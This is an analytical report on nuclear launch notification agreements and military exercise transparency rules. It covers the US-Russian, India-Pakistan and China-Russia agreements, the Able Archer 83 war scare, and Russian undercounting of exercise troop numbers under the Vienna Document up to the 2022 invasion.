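New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russia had already stopped exchanging data under the treaty in 2023. After it expired, Russian officials said they would keep to its limits as long as the United States did.

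The agreements of 1988 and 1989 do not depend on New START, and the State Department confirmed in April 2025 that they would remain in force independently of it. Both have unlimited duration, and either side can leave on 12 months' written notice. Six months after New START expired, nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) still described both states as fulfilling the 1988 agreement. In TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch*, Sergey Karakayev, who commands Russia's missile forces, had earlier confirmed that each side gives at least 24 hours' notice.

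The notices are confidential, so the public evidence of compliance is mostly that neither government accuses the other of breaking the rules. This is decent evidence, because the two governments readily accuse each other on other matters.

In November 2024 Russia also notified the United States before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Dnipro, in Ukraine. This was a real attack, and Washington could learn from the notice only that the missile was not aimed at the United States. A state can therefore send a launch notice without peaceful intentions, solely because it wants to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake.

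Forms of openness that are less useful to each side's own warning crews are faring worse. Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026) reports that Russia has stopped giving the United Nations information about the military satellites it launches. States supply those details after a launch, too late to prevent a false alarm.

### One code for 145 states

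The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation extends launch notices beyond the superpowers. Its 145 participating states promise to notify one another of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, giving the general class of the vehicle and the launch window, area and direction. They also exchange yearly declarations about their missile and space programmes.

But the code sets no deadline and does not firmly define which missiles count. It does not cover cruise missiles, and China, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran have not joined it. Compliance has been uneven. The United States at first withheld its notices while it waited for the launch agreements with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, citing American non-compliance among other complaints. The United States began sending its own in 2010, hoping that Russia would resume. Outsiders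 cannot tell how well either state complies now, because the participants keep the notices confidential.

When a launch notice goes to 145 states, a country under the flight path can be warned without having a treaty with the launching state. The trade-off is that the rules are vague. If a state can send its notice an hour before launch, or decide that a missile does not count, other states can infer little about its intentions from a missing notice.

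### India and Pakistan

In the winter of 1986-87 India held Operation Brasstacks, an exercise that Alberque and colleagues say put more than 500,000 troops in the field. Much of this force was in the Rajasthan desert, from where an armoured thrust could have cut Pakistan in two. Pakistan kept its own armoured formations in the field after their winter exercises and moved some of them to positions that threatened Indian Punjab. In January India rushed troops to the Punjab border. Each government could reasonably see the other's precautions as preparations for war, as Schelling had feared. Diplomats arranged a withdrawal in February.

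After another scare in 1990, over Kashmir, India and Pakistan signed an agreement on exercises in April 1991. It requires 60 days' notice of exercises by a corps, meaning two or more divisions, near the international border, and 30 days' notice of exercises by a division near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The threshold is far higher than the Vienna Document's 9,000 troops, and there are no observers or inspectors. But the agreement also bars a state that exercises near the border from pointing its main force towards the other side, a rule the Vienna Document lacks. This rule directly addresses what frightened Pakistan in 1986, because an army facing away from the border needs time to turn round.

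A second agreement, of October 2005, covers tests of ballistic missiles fired from land or sea at targets on the surface. The testing state must give at least 72 hours' notice of a five-day launch window, through the two foreign ministries and their missions, and must also warn pilots and sailors. The agreement keeps tests physically away from the neighbour:

- no launch site within 40 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control;
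- no flight path closer than 40 kilometres to either;
- no impact closer than 75 kilometres.

Pakistan's radar crews can therefore assume that any missile that flies closer is not a test, whether or not they have received a notice.

The agreement still operates, though officials in both countries complain about tests that the other side should have announced. It also doesn't cover cruise missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. A rule on advance notice could not have helped, because the launch was an accident, but a call on the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations could have. India did not use the hotline, and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was deliberate.

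### China's agreements with its neighbours

Chinese officials often resist giving launch notices to the United States, but China has promised notices to several other states. In 1996 it joined Russia and three Central Asian states in an agreement on their border region that resembles the Vienna Document. The same year it agreed with India to give notice of exercises with 5,000 or more troops near their disputed frontier and set a ceiling of 15,000 troops there. A 2005 protocol set the notice period at 15 days and let the notified side ask for clarification at meetings of local commanders. The agreements with India did not prevent the deadly clash in the Galwan Valley in 2020. The two states had never agreed where the line between them runs, and exercise notices cannot settle that dispute.

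China's launch agreement with Russia, of October 2009, is more detailed than the American-Soviet one. Russia wanted it because China fires most of its long-range tests north or north-east, towards Russian territory. Each state announces launches of ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometres when they fly in listed directions, roughly towards the other. It must do so between 30 days and 24 hours ahead, and confirm the launch within 48 hours afterwards. Each state may skip the advance notice for up to two launches a year. An attacker could exploit this exemption, but it may also have made agreement possible for a military that prizes secrecy, and it limits the number of unannounced launches, which informal lapses would not. In 2020 the two governments extended the agreement to December 2030.

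China has accepted much less with the United States. It turned down an agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, arguing that such a text implies hostility between the parties. In 2014 the two defence ministries instead signed two non-binding memoranda. One sets rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea, and a supplement in 2015 extended it to aircraft. China has refused to apply these rules in parts of the South China Sea that it claims, where many of the encounters happen. The other memorandum provides only a framework for voluntary notification of major military activities.

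The Pentagon believes China also uses military talks as a reward or punishment. China cut off all defence contacts in August 2022 and resumed some of them after a summit in November 2023. China believes that crises come from American behaviour near its coast, and that rules for managing them make such behaviour safer and therefore more frequent. There is also a military argument against notification. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and protects them by hiding and moving them, and American intelligence could learn from a notice when and where to look.

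### Where no rule sets the notice

China and Taiwan have no agreement on exercises, and Beijing, which regards Taiwan as a province, is unlikely to sign one that treats the island as a state. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, arrived in Taipei, Chinese state media published the coordinates of six live-fire zones around Taiwan about a day and a half before the drills began. In April 2025 the Chinese military announced its "Strait Thunder" drills on the morning they started. Both announcements were lawful, and no deadline applied to either. Short notice is therefore normal, and China's neighbours cannot infer its intentions from it.

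Bystanders have the same difficulty. On 21 February 2025 Chinese warships held a live-fire drill in the Tasman Sea, between Australia and New Zealand. Australian air traffic controllers first heard of it from an airline pilot who had picked up the ships' radio warning, and 49 flights changed course. Australia accepted that the drill was legal but complained of short notice, saying navies usually give 12 to 24 hours. China said it had issued repeated safety warnings beforehand.

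The same argument arose on a larger scale on 6 July 2026, when a Chinese submarine fired a ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reported an American official's complaint that the notice came only hours before the launch and lacked detail. *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reported that a State Department delegate told a disarmament conference in Geneva there was "only two hours' notice at best" and that some affected countries received none. New Zealand also said it had learned of the launch hours beforehand. China's defence ministry cited the notice as proof of the armed forces' good faith, according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman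 accused Washington of double standards, since American submarines launch strategic missiles every year.

Both sides agree that China gave the United States notice but disagree about whether it was enough, and no text that binds China in the Pacific sets how much notice is required. On 11 August the United States and forty other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches, in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. China's ambassador rejected the statement as political and said that past voluntary notices did not bind China to give more. Russia's foreign ministry called the appeal unfounded and said it was not addressed to Russia, the Moscow daily Vedomosti reported in *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

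China has owed Russia 24 hours' notice since their 2009 agreement took effect, but it refuses to owe Washington the same. Its position would be stronger if it objected to the 24-hour deadline itself. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks. China has previously supported such general declarations without accepting a deadline for notices.

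### The agreements compared

| Agreement | What triggers a notice | Who receives it, and when | Who can check | In 2026 | Design lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Hazardous activity on the high seas | Ships and aircraft, 3 to 5 days ahead | The other crew | Operating | Forbid conduct that both sides can see, and let the navies review it every year |
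| US-Soviet launches, 1988 | Any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | Risk reduction centre, 24 hours ahead | Each side's satellites and radars | Operating | Choose a trigger that the rival can detect alone |
| US-Soviet strategic exercises, 1989 | One heavy-bomber exercise a year | Risk reduction centre, 14 days ahead | No provision | In force | Do not let the sender pick which exercise counts |
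| India-Pakistan exercises, 1991 | Corps near the border, division near the Line of Control | The other government, 60 or 30 days ahead | No inspectors | Unclear | Restrict where forces point as well as their size |
| China-India border, 1996 and 2005 | 5,000 troops near the line | Border commanders, 15 days ahead | Questions at local meetings | Did not prevent the 2020 clash | Agree first on where the rule applies |
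| US-Russian data centre, 2000 | Launches that warning systems detect | Officers of both states in one room, at once | Each side's own data | Never opened | Bring the information to the people who judge the alarm |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | All participants, no deadline | No provision | Operating unevenly | Fix a deadline and define the trigger |
| India-Pakistan missile tests, 2005 | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Foreign ministries, 72 hours ahead | Each side's radars | Operating, with complaints | Keep tests away from the border, and use the hotline for accidents |
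| China-Russia launches, 2009 | Missiles above 2,000 km range flying towards the other | The other government, 24 hours ahead | Each side's sensors | Extended to 2030 | Limit the exceptions by number |
| US-China memoranda, 2014 | Nothing fixed | Voluntary | No provision | Little used | Without a duty to notify, no notice can be late |

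## Did notification and observers reduce misreading?

People who recommend exercise notification tend to assume that it worked in Europe. Alyson Bailes, then SIPRI's director, wrote in the preface to Lachowski's *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (2004) that the European measures eased tension between the blocs and helped to give the Soviet Union "a militarily uneventful end". Bailes may be right, but the claim is hard to test. Notification can cause misreading as well as prevent it, because a neighbour that expects an exercise may mistake a real attack for one. Crises that notification prevented would also leave little evidence for historians to study.

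### How much states used the rules

After Helsinki, NATO states began sending notices at once, but the Soviet bloc did not. NATO (1975) noted that the Eastern countries had yet to announce a major manoeuvre or invite observers. By late January 1976 NATO states had announced seven exercises, including all those above 25,000 troops, a British minister told Parliament, according to its record of debates, Hansard (1976). Moscow sent its first notice on 4 January 1976, for a manoeuvre near the Turkish coast, and invited observers. Roy Mason, Britain's defence secretary, said in a February debate that the Soviets "realise that they are on test" (Hansard, 1976).

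Some American officials were hopeful. A declassified US paper, posted by Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, argued that the terms of the measures mattered less than the principle. Moscow had formally accepted that information about manoeuvres could prevent misconceptions, and the Soviet news agency TASS had given the measures nearly one of its four and a half pages on the Final Act. But few invitations followed. By the mid-1980s Britain's defence ministry had sent only three observers to Warsaw Pact manoeuvres, two in 1978 and one in 1979, according to Hansard's *Warsaw Pact manoeuvres observers*.

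The Stockholm rules, in force from 1987, produced many more notices. Lachowski counted the exercises that states held above the notification thresholds:

| Exercises held by | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1997 | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NATO states | 21 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Warsaw Pact states or its former members | 25 | 22 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral and non-aligned states | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
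| All of them | 48 | 39 | 27 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

States held 124 notifiable exercises in the first four years and 58 in the next thirteen. The annual number fell by about four-fifths between 1987 and 1990, while the rules stayed the same, and it remained in single figures after states lowered the threshold from 13,000 troops to 9,000 in 1992. Lachowski attributes the decline to better political relations, smaller budgets and armies, and new strategies. The Soviet Union planned four notifiable exercises for 1991, but it cut three to below the threshold and cancelled the fourth.

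Inspections also began quickly. In August 1987 an American team inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, although the Soviet government had once called Eisenhower's inspection plan a cover for spying. The inspections did change what each side could see. But the busiest years for notices were also the years in which Gorbachev was trying to end the confrontation, so they provide little evidence of how the rules work between states that expect a fight.

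### Ukraine and Russia in 2014

The war in Ukraine gave the inspection rules a harder test. Shakirov (2019), in *The Future of the Vienna Document*, a paper for the Moscow think tank PIR Center, cites OSCE figures showing that 27 states had made 19 verification visits to Ukraine by the end of October 2014. Eleven states, including Ukraine, had made five to Russia. The 19 visits probably exceeded Ukraine's quotas, which suggests that Kyiv wanted foreign officers there. The five in Russia may be little more than its quotas required.

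In early March Ukraine also invited a group of foreign officers under the Vienna Document's provision for voluntary visits, which no state had used before. The group tried several times to enter Crimea, but unidentified armed men kept it out each time. The officers could therefore confirm that armed men were blocking access to Ukrainian territory, but they could not identify or count the forces on the peninsula.

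The troops had already arrived by then. In February, Russia had ordered a large snap exercise, which it described as a test of its military reforms, as it had its other snap exercises. According to Anthony's *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe* (2015), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, the exercise appears to have put in place forces that later took part in the operation in Crimea and to have provided cover for the movement of special forces and airborne troops.

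Shakirov cites Johan Engvall of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, who calls the Vienna Document a "fair-weather" tool, too weak for a severe crisis. That is fair as a judgement on crisis management, but the document was never likely to stop a government that had decided to seize territory. Crimea was closer to a case of a drill helping to hide an operation, which is the opposite of a harmless drill frightening a neighbour.

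### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83, a NATO command post exercise of November 1983, is the most famous example of a drill that frightened a rival. Headquarters rehearsed the steps for authorising and launching nuclear weapons. The exercise was the last part of Autumn Forge, a series of much larger manoeuvres that included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. In the script, Soviet forces crossed into West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally with an all-out attack.

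Relations were already bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American medium-range missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

The main evidence for a real war scare is a February 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel whose staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) sets out the report's findings. The Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence flights, well above the number for earlier exercises. It grounded other aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep them ready for combat, and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would fire them. The board thought the United States might unintentionally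 have put relations on "a hair trigger".

Much of the detail comes from Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US air forces in Europe. His January 1989 memorandum appears in the National Security Archive's copy of an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's official history. On 5 November Perroots read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes, which would mean at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to the whole force. One squadron had asked to fly without its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

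Perroots advised against raising the real alert level of American forces. Four weeks later, another intelligence report stated that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given" if this information had been available at the time. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If American aircraft had gone on alert as well, Soviet commanders would have had better reason to fear an attack, which is the cycle Schelling described.

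Several historians doubt that Moscow ever feared an attack. Simon Miles makes the case in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. Miles argues that most accounts of a near-war go back to the recollections of one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. RYAN, the KGB warning programme that Gordievsky blamed for the panic, was still a research project in 1983.

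Miles found that Warsaw Pact officials knew a great deal about the exercise:

- An East German military paper laid out the script in advance and noted that the nuclear escalation did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation.
- Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war.
- An officer of the Soviet General Staff later said that the military listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release channels and believed it would recognise a real order.
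- The Czechoslovak military intelligence report on Autumn Forge gave Able Archer barely more than a page.

A pre-emptive strike would also have needed the approval of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed only domestic business.

Miles's evidence has gaps too. The KGB's archives remain closed, the archives of Moscow's allies show only what Moscow shared with them, and retired Soviet officers may prefer to remember themselves as calm. The official American history concludes that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than it had to earlier NATO exercises, but that the reason remains unclear.

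Both accounts can be largely right. Miles is persuasive that nobody in the Politburo came close to ordering a strike. But a small suspicion of attack is enough for a commander to arm some aircraft, and armed aircraft on 30-minute alert are dangerous whatever the Politburo is discussing. American analysts argued in 1984 that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had thought an attack possible. The board objected that the analysts had never specified what precautions they would expect to see if the fear was real.

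Even the dates of Able Archer are disputed. Perroots remembered the exercise starting on 3 November, and Miles gives 7 to 11 November. A letter to the journal *Survival*, reprinted as Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), uses an American after-action report to reject another historian's dates of 2 to 11 November. If Miles is right, the Soviet alert began five days before the exercise and may have been set off by something else, such as the preparatory messages that moved NATO forces on paper through the stages of alert.

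### No duty to announce a headquarters exercise

NATO did not have to announce Able Archer. The Helsinki rules, as Darilek (1998) summarises them, made notification voluntary for manoeuvres of fewer than 25,000 troops, and a headquarters exercise like Able Archer puts few troops in the field. The later Stockholm and Vienna rules also count troops in the field.

Germany proposed in 1991 that states should announce command post exercises and open them to inspection, but the proposal never became part of the Vienna Document. Over the following years, armies trained more in headquarters with computer simulations, so their exercises fell below the notification thresholds more often. In 1999 Germany asked Russia to explain Zapad-99, a command and staff exercise that simulated a NATO attack on Belarus and Kaliningrad and allegedly involved up to 50,000 troops. Russia replied that the exercise had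 not reached the notifiable level.

In 1983 the Warsaw Pact already had most of what a notice of the exercise would have contained, from Rupp and from its own monitoring. The officials who had this information seem to have been calm, which supports the basic idea of notification. But Soviet air units still went on alert. Either the information didn't reach their commanders, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995, or it didn't fully reassure them. A notice would at least have given every Soviet headquarters the same start and end dates, so an officer could ask whether a message sent on 2 November was part of the exercise.

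The Americans did send Moscow one signal that the exercise was a rehearsal, by keeping President Reagan, Vice-President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it. This was better evidence than a notification form for an observer who could follow the movements of American leaders, since a government about to start a nuclear war would need them at their posts.

### Do exercises provoke rivals?

Counting many episodes is one way to avoid the arguments over single ones. Kuo and Blankenship (2022), in *Deterrence and Restraint*, studied joint military exercises from 1973 to 2003, when states began a new one every 8.9 days on average. They used directed pairs of states, which count Russia's behaviour towards Poland separately from Poland's towards Russia. Because states that are already quarrelling are more likely to hold exercises, they also used a two-stage model, a type that usually estimates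 first which states hold exercises and then whether the exercises add to the risk of conflict.

Kuo and Blankenship found that joint exercises in general do not escalate conflict, and that exercises with formal allies make escalation less likely. They argue that exercises deter rivals, while the alliance discourages a country with a powerful ally from starting a fight. Jordan Bernhardt and Lauren Sukin similarly found in 2021 that American and South Korean exercises did not systematically provoke North Korea.

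These results are evidence against the view that exercises are generally provocative. They are less informative about notification, because Kuo and Blankenship distinguished exercises with allies from other exercises, not announced exercises from unannounced ones.

An average can also fail to reflect a rare disaster. One exercise every 8.9 days makes about 1,270 over the 31 years. If one in a thousand led to a dangerous misreading and notices halved that risk, the data would contain about one such case without notices and perhaps none with them. No statistical model could distinguish that difference from chance. Exercise notification is meant to prevent such events, so it could be well worth having even if the data showed no effect.

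### Did transparency cause the calm?

Comparing states that accept such rules with states that do not is also a problem, because governments that want good relations are more likely to sign and comply. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of neighbours, 50 pairs are friendly and 50 are hostile. In a given decade, one in ten friendly pairs and half of the hostile pairs have a crisis. Forty friendly pairs and ten hostile pairs sign a notification agreement that has no effect. The signatories would have nine crises and the others 21. A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that the agreement had more than halved the number of crises.

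Europe's history fits this pattern closely. Moscow accepted inspectors after Gorbachev had decided to improve relations, and the number of large exercises fell as the Soviet Union ran out of money and allies. In *Undermining a measure of confidence*, Hughes (2021) found no sign that Russian exercises made NATO see Russia as a threat between 1992 and 1998, and notes that Russia could not afford large ones. Lachowski thinks political change did more than confidence building to make possible the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

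Transparency did not keep suspicion down once relations soured, even when states had accurate figures on each other's forces. Richter (2018), in *The Implications of the State of Conventional Arms Control for European Security*, describes NATO countries and Russia each treating the other's deployments and manoeuvres as proof of hostile plans, although they still exchanged data on their forces every year. Richter complains that some Western studies described the troops of Russia's Western Military District as massed against the Baltic states. The district borders eight countries, and its new divisions were going to the Ukrainian frontier.

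Defenders of the rules reasonably reply that refusing to be open is itself informative. Friendly states tend to sign and comply, which makes the statistics unreliable but also makes a refusal stand out to a worried neighbour. The agreement can work by helping states tell who is friendly, even if it makes no one friendlier.

Hughes, who calls the notification rules a "tripwire", offers the best evidence that NATO used them as one. Hughes studied NATO's reactions to Soviet and Russian exercises from 1980 to 2017 and found that an exercise's size and composition seldom changed how threatened the alliance felt. Apparent breaches of the rules did, because NATO took them as a sign that Moscow was not committed to rules at all. In 1984, for example, NATO's political committee recorded that Moscow had properly announced an exercise of 60,000 troops but had invited no Western observers.

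However, Hughes's evidence is about what NATO believed, and an unannounced exercise can also cause a false alarm. The unannounced exercises around Poland in 1981 gave good reason to suspect intimidation, but the Soviet army did not invade.

A state's refusal or silence is also informative only where it has promised to be open. When unidentified men turned inspectors away from Crimea in 2014, it was a strong signal to Europe because the host government had invited the inspectors. Russia's snap exercise a few weeks earlier was a much weaker signal because such exercises need no advance notice. If NATO kept quiet about Able Archer, Moscow could learn nothing from the silence, because NATO had never agreed to announce its headquarters exercises.

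## Where did verification and compliance break down?

Until 2022, Russian officials mostly argued that an exercise was too small or too sudden for a given Vienna Document rule to apply, rather than refusing outright to follow the document, and they could often cite a paragraph in support. In the weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia and Belarus went further by cancelling inspections and evading questions. After the invasion, Russia stopped supplying data. Several Western states have since stopped carrying out parts of the document towards Russia, which Russia cites as its reason for not supplying data.

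### Just under 13,000 troops

Russia holds a large strategic exercise each year, rotating between the west (Zapad), the south (Kavkaz), the centre (Tsentr) and the east (Vostok). An analysis that NATO published after Zapad 2017 compares the troop numbers that Russia's defence ministry announced with estimates of the real ones:

| Exercise | Announced | Estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *West and south* | | |
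| Kavkaz 2008 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Kavkaz 2012 | 8,000 | No estimate |
| Zapad 2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | 60,000 to 70,000 |
| *Centre and east* | | |
| Vostok 2010 | 20,000 | No estimate |
| Tsentr 2011 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | 95,000 | 100,000 to 160,000 |

All six announced figures for the west and south are below 13,000, the number at which a host must invite observers. According to NATO, the Vienna Document does not cover the central and eastern districts. Russia announced 20,000 or more troops for three of the four exercises there. An army that needs 95,000 troops to rehearse a war in its central district is unlikely to use only 12,000 to rehearse one against NATO.

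The estimates are somewhat doubtful too. The 40,000 for 2008 appears to be the size of the force that entered Georgia days after the exercise, which may differ from the force that took part in it. Russia's own figures are also unreliable, even where no rule gives it a reason to undercount. In *Rehearsals for war*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, the Russian military analyst Aleksandr Golts examines a snap exercise in the east in July 2013. The defence ministry announced 160,000 soldiers and 13,000 pieces of equipment, including 5,000 tanks and armoured vehicles. Golts calculates that Russia would have had to move some 4,000 vehicles across the country in two or three days to reach that number, but the minister said the army had used 700 railway carriages. Golts suspects that most of the soldiers never went anywhere.

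The Russian military gave both the low and the high figure for Kavkaz 2016. When the exercise began on 5 September, the defence ministry put it at about 12,500 troops, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2016). Four days later Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told journalists that more than 120,000 people had taken part. According to TASS (2016), he explained that this total included civilians from ministries and specialists from the central bank, who had joined at different times in three military districts. He said that no more than 12,500 troops had taken part at any one time in the Southern Military District, which "does not contradict the Vienna Document".

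Gerasimov's position was defensible on the wording of the document, because the thresholds apply to the number of troops involved at the same time. An army that sends out 12,500 soldiers on Monday, then replaces them with a different 12,500 on Tuesday, never reaches 13,000. But his assurance covered only the Southern district, and the document also applies to the Western one. The Ukrainian Foreign Ministry's *Comment of the MFA of Ukraine on Russia's large-scale military exercises* (2016) also objected that a snap inspection on 25 to 31 August had been the first phase of the same exercise. *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary by Igor Sutyagin for the London defence institute RUSI, gives a still higher total of 222,000. Sutyagin attributes it to the Russians, but it is far above the figure Gerasimov gave.

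### The argument over Zapad 2017

The ministry assigned 10,200 of the 12,700 troops for Zapad 2017 to Belarus, including 2,000 Russians, and the other 2,500 to Russia. The Belarusian part was therefore large enough to need a notice but too small to need observers. The Russian part needed neither, and Russia sent no notice.

Sutyagin tried to reconstruct the real number of soldiers from public statements by Russian and Belarusian officials. The head of the airborne forces had named divisions with at least 19,000 soldiers, the Baltic Fleet's commander had promised that all his land units would take part (11,700), and a remark by the Belarusian defence minister implied that two Arctic brigades would too (9,800). Adding the declared 12,700 gives about 54,000, but Sutyagin's own total was 65,000 to 70,000. The method also assumes that every soldier in a named unit went into the field.

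Other analysts gave lower estimates. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, cites an estimate of 45,000 by the American analyst Michael Kofman and a detailed assessment of about 48,000, with 23,000 of them in the officially declared areas. Before the exercise, Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had both spoken of 100,000. Giles found no visible evidence for that number, or for a Ukrainian claim of 240,000.

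*Russia Showcases Military Capabilities* (Tennis, 2017) reports that Western governments eventually conceded that the true figure was probably closer to the official one. That is compatible with Kofman's estimate of 45,000, which is nearer to Russia's declared 12,700 than to 100,000 but still three and a half times the declared figure. Russia had undercounted, and it then used the overcount by NATO's leaders to distract from this. NATO's analysis fairly replies that no member of the Vienna Document should have to estimate the size of another's exercises.

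Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one exercise. NATO's spokesperson said that the simultaneous activities across Russia "constituted a single strategic exercise". Giles warns that counting NATO's activities this way would merge many small, unrelated drills into one imaginary operation. The Vienna Document doesn't settle the question, and the American armed forces also measure each exercise in a series separately. In this case NATO had the better argument, because the commander of Russia's ground forces, General Salyukov, said afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise". By Sutyagin's account, Russia had also presented a 2009 exercise, Osen ("Autumn"), as three separate ones.

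The two hosts also differed in how open they were. Belarus briefed Western countries in advance and let foreign officers, the OSCE and the Red Cross watch parts of the exercise. Russia admitted military attachés to a visitors' day near St Petersburg.

### Snap exercises

In late February 2014, as Russia was seizing Crimea, its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced a snap inspection of 150,000 soldiers. His deputy, Anatoly Antonov, then had to explain how this fitted the Vienna Document. Golts quotes him as saying that only 38,000 of the troops, from the ground forces, airborne forces and marines, fell under the document's requirements, and for "just 72 hours". Most of the rest were supposedly east of the Urals.

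The 72 hours mattered because a host need not invite observers to a snap exercise until the fourth day. The exercise ran from 28 February to 3 March. Russia then declared it over but left the troops near the Ukrainian border, on the pretext that each unit was now holding a separate exercise, with a march of more than 500 kilometres to an unfamiliar training ground. The threshold for observers applies to each exercise separately, and none of these was large enough to meet it. Russia could therefore assemble the force and keep it there without having to invite observers.

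A year later Russia's neighbours disagreed about whether it had broken any rule. On 16 March 2015 Russia announced another snap exercise, in the Arctic and the west, again with 38,000 personnel. Within days it grew to 80,000 personnel, 65 warships and 220 aircraft, according to *Russian snap exercises in the High North*, a case study from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre linked to the alliance. Norway, whose border is close to some of the bases involved, concluded that Russia had complied and did not complain to the OSCE. NATO considered such exercises a breach of the document's spirit. The figures announced in 2014 and 2015 were both just below 40,000, the threshold above which a state must announce an exercise in the second calendar year before it takes place. That may be a coincidence, since the 2015 figure covered much of the Northern Fleet as well as soldiers.

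According to the case study, the 2015 exercise can reasonably be seen as a response to Joint Viking, a Norwegian exercise with 5,000 troops. But Norway had been planning Joint Viking since 2013, so Russia had plenty of time to announce a response. According to Gerasimov, Russia had held 24 large snap exercises by November 2017, or almost five a year since it revived the practice in 2013. Russia had come to train routinely under an exception for surprise tests.

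### Inspections that did not happen

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) records that Latvia asked for an inspection twice in the winter before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 10 January 2022, Latvia asked to inspect an area starting at Bryansk, near the point where Russia, Belarus and Ukraine meet. Russia accepted the next day but cancelled on 21 January, blaming COVID-19. On 3 February, Belarus, which was about to host a large Russian force, turned down a second Latvian request, citing "a sudden increase in coronavirus infections".

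Treating the virus as *force majeure*, which lets a host delay an inspection, was sensible in the first months of the pandemic. But by 2022 Russia was moving more than 100 battalion tactical groups towards Ukraine, each with several hundred soldiers and its own tanks and guns, so it could presumably have received a team of four inspectors. On the day of the invasion it extended its pause on inspections until 21 March, and in May it made the pause indefinite, still citing the Omicron variant.

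Armenia, Poland and Tajikistan, like Russia, still had their pauses officially in force at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Tajikistan accepted an inspection anyway, and Poland voluntarily hosted observers at one military activity. No state tried to inspect Armenia, Poland or Russia that year.

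The quota of three inspections a year would have been a problem even without the pandemic, because Russia's military build-up around Ukraine began in the spring of 2021 and lasted most of a year. If Russia's neighbours had inspected the forces near Belgorod once a month from January 2022, they would have run out of inspections in March.

### Questions before the invasion

Paragraph 16 gives states the right to an explanation within 48 hours, with no quota on requests. In February 2022, Russia's neighbours used it to request explanations from both Russia and Belarus.

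| Date in 2022 | What the neighbours or the host did | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 February | Belarus announced Union Resolve, an exercise with Russia, for 10 to 20 February | Belarus invited observers only from Latvia and Lithuania, and only for the last three days |
| 9 February | Lithuania, also for Latvia and Estonia, asked Belarus for an explanation | On 11 February Belarus called it a snap exercise and said it was below the thresholds |
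| 11 February | Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation | On 13 and 14 February Russia denied any significant activity that it had to report |
| 12 February | Lithuania asked for a meeting with Belarus | On 14 February Belarus attended but gave no clear answers, and Russia stayed away |
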